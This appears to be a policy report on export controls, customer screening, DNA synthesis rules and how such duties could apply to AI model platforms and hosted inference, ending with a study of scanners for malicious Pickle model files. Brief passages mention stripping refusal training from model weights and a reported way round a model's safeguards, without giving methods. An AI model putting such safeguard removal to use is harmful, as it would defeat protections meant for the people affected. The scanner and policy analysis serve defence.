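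Governments can also tell a company directly that a particular deal needs a licence. BIS does this with an "is informed" letter. The company can then no longer say it did not know, and officials can act on secret intelligence without publishing it.

### When does a company "know"?

Under the US regulations, a company knows something if it is certain of it or aware of a "high probability" that it is true. Officials can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them, which lawyers call wilful blindness.

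BIS publishes a list of "red flags", or warning signs. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, and a freight company that appears as the final destination. A seller who notices a red flag has to ask questions. If the bakery has a convincing explanation and the documents support it, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should refuse the order or apply for a licence. The seller also can't avoid red flags by telling its sales staff to stop asking what customers do.

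If there are no red flags, an exporter normally has no duty to verify what a customer says. This keeps the work manageable for companies with thousands of ordinary customers, but it also lets a well-prepared front company avoid detection.

The EU's standard is somewhat narrower. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on surveillance technology, a company is "aware" of a misuse only if it has positive knowledge of it, and a mere possibility is not enough. But companies must also take steps to find out. EU countries can extend the duty to exporters that have grounds for suspicion.

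In the US, the standard of knowledge matters most for catch-all controls and criminal cases. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation and can reach 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company that ships a listed item without a licence, even by honest mistake.

### What do the other parties have to do?

US rules still apply after goods leave the country. A distributor in Turkey that buys an American chip needs a licence to resell it to Russia if the first seller would have needed one to ship it there directly. In practice, American officials have much less power over a Turkish company than over one in Texas.

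Freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies, are normally not responsible for getting the licence. But in some deals where the foreign buyer arranges the shipping, the buyer can accept responsibility in writing, and its American forwarder then counts as the exporter. A separate rule, General Prohibition Ten, forbids anyone to transport, store, finance or otherwise service goods if they know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur.

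A carrier can face civil penalties for helping with an export violation even if it did not know about the violation. In 2011 FedEx paid $370,000 to settle allegations that it had helped with unlawful shipments, including electronic components bound for a trading company in Dubai. It sued the Commerce Department in 2019, arguing that it could not police the contents of millions of packages a day. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022, holding that the department had not clearly exceeded its powers by penalizing carriers that unknowingly help with a violation.

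The EU regulates brokers, whom it defines as people who arrange sales of dual-use items between two countries outside the EU. For example, a broker in Germany might arrange for a Chinese factory to supply a buyer in Iran. Under Article 6, brokers of listed items need authorisation if an authority tells them that the items may be for a weapons programme or another forbidden use. If they already know of such a use, they must notify the authority. Transport, insurance, finance and general advertising do not count as brokering. The US requires arms brokers to register with the State Department, but has no similar register for brokers of dual-use goods.

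Expert help can be as useful to a weapons programme as equipment. Article 8 of the EU regulation therefore covers technical assistance, including repairs, training and spoken advice, under much the same conditions as brokering. US rules restrict Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes even if no American product is involved.

For cloud computing, BIS has put the duty on the customer. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that a provider is not the exporter when a customer uses the provider's computers to create controlled technology and then downloads it abroad. In 2011, BIS added that the provider therefore did not need licences for foreign IT staff with access to customers' controlled data.

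### The exclusion for published technology

The US regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is "published". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines this as "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include material available in public libraries, through subscriptions open to anyone or on a public website.

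The exclusion covers the act of publishing as well as what happens afterwards. BIS said that a researcher does not need a licence to send a paper on controlled technology to a publisher abroad, because the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". By the same reasoning, a company that uploads its model weights for anyone to download and share does not need a licence, even though people in China or Russia can download them.

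This exclusion makes sense because scientists could not publish normally if every journal article needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also relates the exclusion to the free access to information that the First Amendment protects. A licence requirement would also be hard to enforce against one reader when everyone else can get the same file.

Some models are harder to classify as published or unpublished. A model behind a form that accepts everybody is probably published, but an author who approves each person or forbids them to pass the file on has restricted its distribution. The government can also make exceptions and control published material, as it still does with some encryption software and files for 3D-printing key parts of a gun. The EU exempts technology and software "in the public domain", which it defines in similar terms.

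The exclusion covers only the file, so an American who helped a foreign weapons laboratory adapt an open-weight model could still break the rules on supporting such programmes. But those rules apply to the person who gives the help. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at other points, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

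### The control on closed model weights

In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations. A closed model was exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever someone released a stronger open model. Companies based in the US and certain allied countries could also export their weights to most places without a licence.

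The rule also made it a red flag for a cloud provider to help a company based outside the US and certain allied countries train a model above the threshold. BIS said the provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the model, then apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored this might have "aided and abetted" a violation. This was much stricter than the 2009 and 2011 opinions.

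The rule was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. BIS did not formally remove the control on model weights until November 19, 2026.

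Before that, on June 12, 2026, Commerce used another power against two closed models. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the US. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could do the same things.

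The legal basis for this is doubtful. Users of a hosted model get its answers but never its weights. BIS had previously said that potential access to technology does not by itself "release" it, as *Harvard Law Review* notes, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could reply that someone can train a rival model on a large number of answers. A company sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

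The November 2026 rule restricts access to chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres abroad. The rule adds no new control on model weights to replace the old one.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the rule just by spreading the chips across several buildings. Data centres that already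 provide this much computing power to such customers must get a licence within 90 days.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion a risk there. Shipments to many American-owned companies in those countries are exempt but have to be reported. Licences for some sales to China itself carry further conditions. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), a Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an outside laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the US. (Identity checks by cloud companies raise further questions of their own.)

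### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while working for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s. He built a network of suppliers for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and the network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Khan's buyers often ordered parts instead of complete machines, because the parts attracted less attention and many were not on control lists. In 1978 they obtained electrical inverters, which control the speed of a centrifuge's motor, from the British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric. The buyers said the inverters were for a textile mill. Britain restricted such exports after questions in Parliament, but the first batch had already left. The network then tried to buy the components separately so that Pakistan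 could assemble its own inverters.

The seller could have asked why a textile mill needed such specialised equipment. But the inverters were not yet on a control list, and a false statement of use was enough to make an unusual order look ordinary. Listing the inverters made them harder to get. It probably also delayed Pakistan's programme and made it more expensive, although nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Pakistan could still enrich uranium for weapons by the mid-1980s, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

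The network used a factory in Malaysia to supply Libya. B. S. A. Tahir, a Dubai-based businessman, arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering to make centrifuge components under a contract worth about $3.4 million. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. It shipped them to Dubai between late 2002 and August 2003. Malaysia had no general law on dual-use exports at the time, so the company had little legal reason to investigate its customer. The precision of the parts and the use of a trading company in Dubai were possible warning signs, but neither was proof of a weapons programme.

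American and British intelligence services had infiltrated the network and learned that some of the parts were on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. In October 2003 the owner agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials removed the containers. The carrier probably could not have identified the cargo by itself, since few people would recognise a single centrifuge part even if they opened the box.

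Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months after the seizure, which had made the programme harder to deny. The seizure was not the only cause, since Libya was already negotiating with the US and Britain. Libya had spent many years and perhaps $100 million without building a working enrichment plant, partly because it lacked engineers who could assemble and operate the machines.

The Khan network case exposed gaps in the law on middlemen. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all countries to control the export, transit and brokering of weapons-related materials. The EU introduced controls on brokers of dual-use goods in 2009, and Malaysia passed a law on strategic trade in 2010. Some of the network's members went to prison, but Pakistan pardoned Khan.

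### How did Western electronics reach Russia?

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US, the EU and their partners banned sales to Russia of a wide range of electronics, including many chips that also go into cars or washing machines. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and military systems contained at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies.

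Trade fell at first but then largely recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics and an international group of sanctions experts estimated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. These are the goods that the allied governments consider most important for Russian weapons. The figure includes products from Chinese as well as Western manufacturers, so it does not measure smuggling alone.

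Many of the goods went through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and others through Russia's neighbours. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), the economists Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that exports from the EU, the UK and the US to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had risen sharply, particularly those of sanctioned goods. Some of the increase probably met local demand, since these countries had previously bought Western products through Russia. But a sudden rise in a small country's purchases of restricted chips is hard to explain without resale to Russia.

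The controls made the goods more expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the price of export-controlled products China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while the price of similar products it sold to other countries rose by 9%. If Russia paid that much more for everything, it could have bought only about half as many goods with the same budget. Import totals in dollars therefore understate the effect of the controls. Russia still kept making missiles and drones in large numbers.

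Distributors were the weakest point in this chain. Chip makers sell much of their output through them, and a chip may change hands several times before it reaches a factory. In one New York case, two small Brooklyn companies bought electronics from American suppliers and sent more than $7 million worth to Russia through countries such as Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates. Ukrainian forces later found some of the same types of component in captured Russian equipment. A court sentenced one of the organisers to 40 months in prison in January 2025.

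Suppliers could have noticed some of these buyers. In 2023 US agencies warned companies to look out for new customers that were founded after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, were based outside the sanctions coalition and were ordering the most sensitive parts. A company can check a founding date in minutes, but a distributor that sells to another distributor may never see the final customer.

In September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee criticised four chip makers, including Intel and Texas Instruments, for weak oversight of their distributors. The manufacturers were well placed to improve that oversight because they could compare sales across many distributors and had the commercial power to demand records. But they could not trace every chip, especially those that resellers had bought years before.

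### Smuggled AI chips

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe directly, but even 10,000 chips would be enough for a substantial data centre.

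The largest recent case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. US officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The US did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List until November 2026, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). A criminal investigation has not led to a conviction.

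A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, about a separate investigation, links Megaspeed's former chief executive to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. This is one news outlet's allegation. The law is also partly uncertain, because a chip can stay in Singapore or Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. According to the November 2026 rule, some earlier arrangements of this kind were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable.

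Nvidia was in a better position than the shipping companies to understand the trade. It knew how many chips it was selling, and could have asked whether a customer had the buildings, electricity and clients to use them. It stopped sales one month after the request for records, which suggests that it could act quickly once officials got involved. How much Nvidia knew before then is not public.

Smaller cases had more obvious warning signs. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged front company had "Realtor" in its name but had never sold any property. According to the charges, an electronics supplier in Alabama provided chips to the group, which exported 400 Nvidia A100s. Investigators stopped two later shipments. A property company buying AI chips is similar to BIS's example of the bakery and the lasers,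 but such a red flag won't stop a sale if the supplier is part of the scheme.

In another case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A carrier who read the paperwork would have seen a description of ordinary computer parts. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) found the same combination of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025.

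Inspections can fail too. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with helping to divert servers to China. They alleged that the group used thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real servers had left. An inspector who only counts boxes will miss such a swap, but switching the machines on or checking them remotely might reveal it.

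The restrictions have raised prices in China. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that smuggled servers with Nvidia's B200 chips cost about 50% more there than in the US. It also estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Chinese companies with enough money could therefore get advanced chips, but without the normal warranty or technical support. It is much harder to say how far the restrictions delayed Chinese AI models, because the companies also improved their methods and rented chips abroad.

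BIS has tried to close some of these routes without waiting for prosecutions. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three guidance documents BIS issued in May 2025, including one on preventing chip diversion. Companies had to treat some customers' access to advanced computing power as a red flag, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. A year later, BIS confirmed that licence requirements also apply to the foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A seller now has to find out whether a customer in Singapore is owned by such a company.

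### How often do companies report red flags?

Nobody publishes a good count of how many red flags exporters notice, investigate or ignore. American exporters have no general duty to report a suspicious order that they refuse, so the buyer can try another supplier. EU exporters must notify the authorities when they know of certain forbidden uses, but there is no public total of these notifications.

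The best available figures come from banks, which must report suspicious payments under a different law. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit counted 333 reports of suspected evasion of export controls on Russia between June 2022 and July 2023, covering nearly $1 billion in transactions. Banks can see payments to several suppliers, which an individual exporter can't, and BIS has used their reports to find new suspects. But the number of reports rose after the agencies told banks what to look for, so it doesn't measure how common evasion was.

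Governments also have to give companies information. Since 2022 BIS has sent some exporters "red flag" letters that name customers suspected of sending goods to Russia. Exporters that receive a letter must investigate further before selling to those customers again. These letters are more useful than a general warning because most suppliers cannot find out on their own where a customer's customer sends its goods.

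Penalties give companies a reason to look for violations, although some have been small. In 2021 the Singapore subsidiary of Avnet, one of the world's largest electronics distributors, agreed to pay about $1.5 million to settle criminal liability after two former employees helped customers get American goods to Iran and China. Avnet's worldwide sales that year were more than $19 billion. The delivery company DHL paid $9.4 million in 2009 over shipments to Iran, Sudan and Syria, and many of the violations concerned missing records. Being put on the Entity List can hurt a company that depends on American products much more than a fine, because its suppliers may have to stop selling to it.

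## How far do these precedents carry over to AI models?

The precedents carry over fairly well to models a platform runs for its users, but poorly to models people download. Sellers of chemicals and chips can count what they sell, and their customers usually have to come back for more. Someone who downloads a model needs only one copy and can share it with anyone. The closest precedent is DNA synthesis, where companies make genetic material to order and many check both the order and the customer.

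### Which duties depend on physical goods?

Many duties in the older systems rely on a property of physical goods. Downloaded models lack most of these properties, but hosted inference has substitutes for several.

| Duty | Why it works for physical goods | Downloaded models | Hosted inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or record quantities | Making more of the product takes more material | One copy allows unlimited use | The platform can count and cap requests |
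| Report unusual orders | Size, combination and frequency hint at the purpose | A harmful download looks like any other | Prompts and outputs can reveal the purpose |
| Report thefts and losses | Missing stock shows up in an inventory | Copying leaves the original in place | The user never receives the file |
| Seize or recall goods | Each item is in one place | Deleting one copy does not affect the others | The platform can switch the model off |
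| Check the customer | The customer must return to buy more | The platform gets one chance, and the customer can pass the file on | The platform can repeat the check |

The most important difference is that a model can be copied, so blocking most attempts to get one may not limit how many people end up with it. Suppose ten people each try to buy the same amount of a banned chemical, and each has a 90% chance of being stopped. On average, a tenth of the chemical gets through. If they each try to get a banned model instead, with the same odds and independent outcomes, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds and can give copies to anyone who was stopped.

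This assumes that the successful person shares the model and that the others know where to look. Many people don't, and most of the models that Civitai deleted have not turned up on Hugging Face. So incomplete controls can still reduce casual use of a model, but they do much less against a group whose members help each other.

A ban on a model doesn't affect people who already have a copy, because the file never runs out the way a supply of a banned chemical does. But models become outdated, and people who want a better one have to find a new file, which gives platforms another chance to apply their rules.

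Copying makes enforcement easier in one way. Once a platform has decided to ban a file, it can find and delete every identical copy on its own servers with little effort, whereas a customs officer has to open each container.

### What still carries over?

Distribution of AI models is concentrated, as the supply of methamphetamine precursors was before the US closed two large suppliers in 1995. Fewer than 3,000 accounts made all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, so a platform could affect a large share of downloads by acting against a few uploaders. However, the shortage after the 1995 closures lasted only months, and a website can be quicker to replace than a chemical supplier, as the archive of Civitai's models showed.

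The most capable base models also come from only a few suppliers, and other people turn them into derivatives. A base model plays a similar role to a key drug precursor. Its developer can take precautions that affect every later derivative. Evo 2's developers, for example, left certain viruses out of its training data. A hosting platform gets involved later and can't change how the developer trained the model.

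Most uses of chemicals, lasers and AI models are lawful, so a rule that burdens every transaction mostly burdens honest people. But a company selling chemicals or lasers can check whether an order fits the customer's trade. That check is less useful for language models, because even a bakery, which has no obvious need for lasers, could easily have a use for one.

### Should the law treat models as dual-use goods?

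Gorwa and Veale compare models to dual-use technologies and argue that platforms therefore need to look beyond the usual trade-off between free expression and public safety. A single image may distress the people who see it, but someone could connect a generative model to an automated system that spreads its output across the internet. A skilled user can start from a general-purpose model that was not built for harm.

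The US government adopted similar language in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large, general models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It applied even if the developer had added safeguards. The order required developers to report on their training and safety tests, but did not require a licence to publish a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

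In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against judging models this way. They argue that harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email can read like ordinary business correspondence, and the danger may be entirely in the link the sender adds. This is a good objection to blaming a general language model for every fraud. It is much weaker for an adapter that someone built to make sexual images of one woman, because the purpose is clear from the product.

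In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on dual-use models with widely available weights. The agency asked how much these models added to the risks already posed by closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead. The agency's question is still the right one, but its findings predate Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 by two years.

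Classifying AI models as dual-use would not determine which duties a platform should have. Export controls are the main law on dual-use goods, and US controls exempt anything published for anyone to download.

### Designer precursors and derivative models

Uploaders can evade a ban on a model much as drug producers evade chemical controls by using designer precursors. If a platform blocks a file by its hash, an uploader can change one of the model's billions of numbers, which gives the file a new hash and normally leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

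Officials have trouble recognising new designer drug precursors, and platforms have a similar problem with new versions of AI models. According to the European Commission, law enforcement officers carry devices that compare a sample's spectrum with a stored library, but the spectrum of a new designer precursor is typically unknown. A list of known model files would likewise miss a new version. Traffickers and uploaders can also use false labels to avoid detection.

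The parallel fails on lawful use because designer precursors have almost none, whereas most derivative models are harmless. Even uncensored models have legitimate users, such as security researchers who need to reproduce an attack or novelists writing violent scenes that ordinary models refuse to produce.

The comparison with chemical precursors also fails because a model's behaviour is harder to predict. Chemists can often tell from a molecule's structure whether producers could turn it into a listed precursor, but nobody can tell how a model will behave from its weights so easily. The size of a modification is not a reliable guide either, since a small adapter may enable an image model to depict a particular person, while months of further training on legal documents may not make a language model any more dangerous.

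The platforms' task is easier in one respect, because derivative models are on the main platforms, often with a tag or description that advertises what they do, whereas honest chemical companies almost never see designer precursors. A platform could find many of these models by searching for such tags and descriptions, at least until uploaders learned to leave them out.

### What would a family-wide listing cover?

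The EU plans to ban whole groups of designer precursors at once. The European Commission could list changes to a base molecule, or name a type of derivative and set limits, such as a maximum number of carbon atoms. The US and China have gone further and listed some families without such limits.

These lists can include chemicals that nobody has yet used. In March 2024 every member of the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add several derivatives to the stricter of its two tables, although authorities had never detected most of them.

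A regulator could define a family of AI models by ancestry or by purpose. A ban based on ancestry, such as one covering every derivative of Stable Diffusion, would be easy to write, but it would remove thousands of harmless models along with the harmful ones. Enforcing it would also require knowing which model an uploader started from, which is often hard to establish.

A definition by purpose could cover any adapter made to produce sexual images of a real person without consent. Like a definition by chemical family, it would include versions that nobody has made yet. Minnesota's law and the UK's proposed offence already take roughly this approach to certain tools. This would burden lawful users little, but someone would have to judge each model's purpose, whereas a chemist can compare a molecule with a formula.

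Uncensored language models are harder to define sensibly. A ban on all models that don't refuse requests would include small, old ones that can't do anything dangerous. A narrower definition might cover only derivatives that lack refusals and whose base model exceeds some threshold in tests of abilities such as hacking. This resembles the Commission's method of choosing a base molecule and listing a limited number of changes. The narrower ban would still affect some security researchers, who want capable models for the same reason attackers do.

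The EU's proposed exception for researchers who need only a little of a banned precursor would not work well for model downloads. A model has no equivalent of a small quantity, because a researcher with one copy has the whole model. An exception for models would have to depend on who the researcher is and how securely they keep the file, or else give them access through hosted inference.

Side effects on research are a concern even for chemicals. In the Commission's survey, 15 companies reported that the growth of the illegal trade in designer precursors had harmed the industry. Six of them said it had made research on new chemicals harder and more expensive by restricting access to certain substances. The sample is small, but these substances had hardly any lawful use, whereas a broad ban on derivative models would affect far more people.

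Checking products against a new listing would also cost more for AI models than for chemicals. The Commission assumes that a chemical company needs about an hour and a half to check whether it sells a given substance. For about 30 newly listed substances and 1,200 companies, this comes to €1.9 million. These companies know what is in their catalogues, whereas Hugging Face would have to search millions of files that other people made.

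### Hosted inference as a repeated sale

Gorwa and Veale describe how Algorithmia, an early model marketplace founded in 2013, took a fee each time someone sent a request to a model it hosted, so each request was in effect a small sale. Platforms that charge for hosted inference today also deal with their users repeatedly, and can refuse a user's next request if the last one was suspicious.

Several ideas from the explosives rules fit this arrangement. A platform could look for repeated requests from one account, compare activity across many models and investigate unusual patterns. It would often have better evidence than a chemical seller, because a request to undress a woman in a photograph is unambiguous, unlike an order for a common cleaning product.

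Users could still divide a task among several providers, just as a chemical buyer can split an order between shops. They also keep whatever the model has already produced. Reading prompts is more intrusive than recording who bought a litre of acid, because people write to language models about their health, work and families.

Controls on hosted inference may matter most for the largest open-weight models. An image adapter runs on a good home computer, but the largest language models need several expensive data-centre chips, so most people who want to use one must either rent chips or pay someone else to run the model. Strict rules for hosted inference could push determined users towards renting, because a company that only rents out chips may not see the prompts.

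### How does DNA synthesis screening work?

Researchers can design a stretch of DNA or RNA on a computer and order it like any other laboratory supply, as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains in *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The product is physical, but its value and danger lie mainly in the information it carries, so it is more like an AI model than fertiliser or a computer chip is.

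The danger became clear in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first screening software to the mid-2000s, when private organisations developed it for synthesis companies to use voluntarily.

The company first compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If there is a match, it must find out whether the customer has a legitimate reason for wanting the material. A vaccine laboratory might have one, but an unknown person with a home address would need to explain much more.

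US government guidance also recommends that customers who pass on such material verify the next recipient and that everyone involved keep records of the transfer, according to *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. A platform could make these steps a condition of a model's licence, but it would have no way of knowing whether downloaders complied.

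Checking both the order and the customer leaves the company with fewer difficult decisions. It can easily send ordinary sequences to ordinary laboratories and save its detailed questions for the few dangerous sequences. Checking only customers would miss a respectable scientist's suspicious order, and checking only sequences would stop vaccine research.

### What does the law require of DNA companies?

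On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy, NSTM-6, which will apply in full from October 2027. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

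A certified supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. It must use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier can't conceal a suspicious order.

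Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives large institutions a strong reason to supervise their staff. The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories and individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening.

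A similar funding condition for AI would probably achieve less. DNA companies want to sell to federally funded laboratories, so the government can influence these companies by setting conditions on how the laboratories spend their money. A free archive of deepfake models has no such customers, so the government can't influence it this way.

Congress is considering wider duties. If enacted, the Senate bill, S. 3741, would give the government a year to issue binding rules for screening orders and customers. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. A House bill introduced on August 31 was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026).

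GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping. California has considered its own requirements, but one of the letter's signatories warns in The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* that a patchwork of state rules would be "easy to route around".

The EU is also still working on a law. The European Commission's proposed regulation, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent" and says this weakens prevention. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains that the proposal would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for machines that make DNA.

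Health ministers held only a first debate on this regulation on June 16, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*. At the same meeting, they agreed their position on a companion directive about modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. BILL's *European Biotech Act* page lists the regulation as awaiting the European Parliament's first-reading position and shows no activity after June 16.

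International sales may spread screening faster than legislation does. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers could adopt American standards to keep access to the US market. Model platforms that depend on American customers or payment companies might do the same, as Civitai did when its card processor threatened to stop serving it.

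### Do DNA companies comply?

Voluntary screening has left serious gaps. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening, reports that in recent tests several US companies were willing to ship fragments of dangerous, regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions. This shows that a buyer refused by one company may only need to try another. However, a fragment is not a working virus, and the result doesn't show what share of the industry would fail.

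NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* acknowledges that screening can also fail, because people can use biological AI tools to evade it. NIST is therefore due to test both screening services and suppliers under the new US policy. Previous US policy relied on companies to vouch for themselves.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets out the organisation's goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some suppliers would still not screen even if these goals were met, so Sentinel Bio also wants enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily tell which companies would let an order through.

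Such secrecy would be difficult for a hosting platform, because an uploader can see at once if a model is no longer online and try again with a new version. A DNA company that fills an order by mistake usually supplies one customer, while a harmful model that gets past a platform's checks is available to everyone until somebody notices.

A DNA company also knows exactly what it is making, because the customer has to send the full sequence. A platform receives a finished model file and may have to run it to find out what it does. Hosted inference is somewhat closer to DNA synthesis, because the user has to send a request and the platform can inspect the result before delivering it.

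Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are the nearest equivalent to downloaded models. The new US policy requires them to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Developers can similarly train a model to refuse requests, but someone with the weights can remove that training and upload the altered model for others.

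## Can a platform screen models at upload?

A platform can easily check every upload for malicious code and for copies of models it has already banned. Finding out what a new model can do is much harder, because someone has to run it, and further training can bring out abilities that did not show up in testing. Thorough tests are therefore realistic only for the small share of uploads most likely to be dangerous.

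### Scanning files for malicious code

Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code. The risk comes mainly from Pickle, a file format that stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it. An attacker can add harmful instructions to the file. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data, so they are much safer to load.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

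A scanner reads the instructions in a model file without running them. Most scanners check the functions a file uses against lists of safe and dangerous ones, but many functions have both legitimate and malicious uses. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 files in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were ordinary models for recognising objects in pictures. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, had a "caution" label. Users who see so many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

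The researchers also compared four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, and DITTO is the researchers' own tool.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
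| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could scan. PickleScan's perfect score on malicious files therefore overstates its performance, because at least seven of the 18 files it could not scan were malicious.

DITTO follows the steps of loading a file without executing the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to check whether the steps look like normal loading. Its results depend on which language model it uses. With one alternative, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although most of these were demonstrations that would have done no real damage. DITTO's developers assembled the test files, so the tool may do worse against attacks they did not think of.

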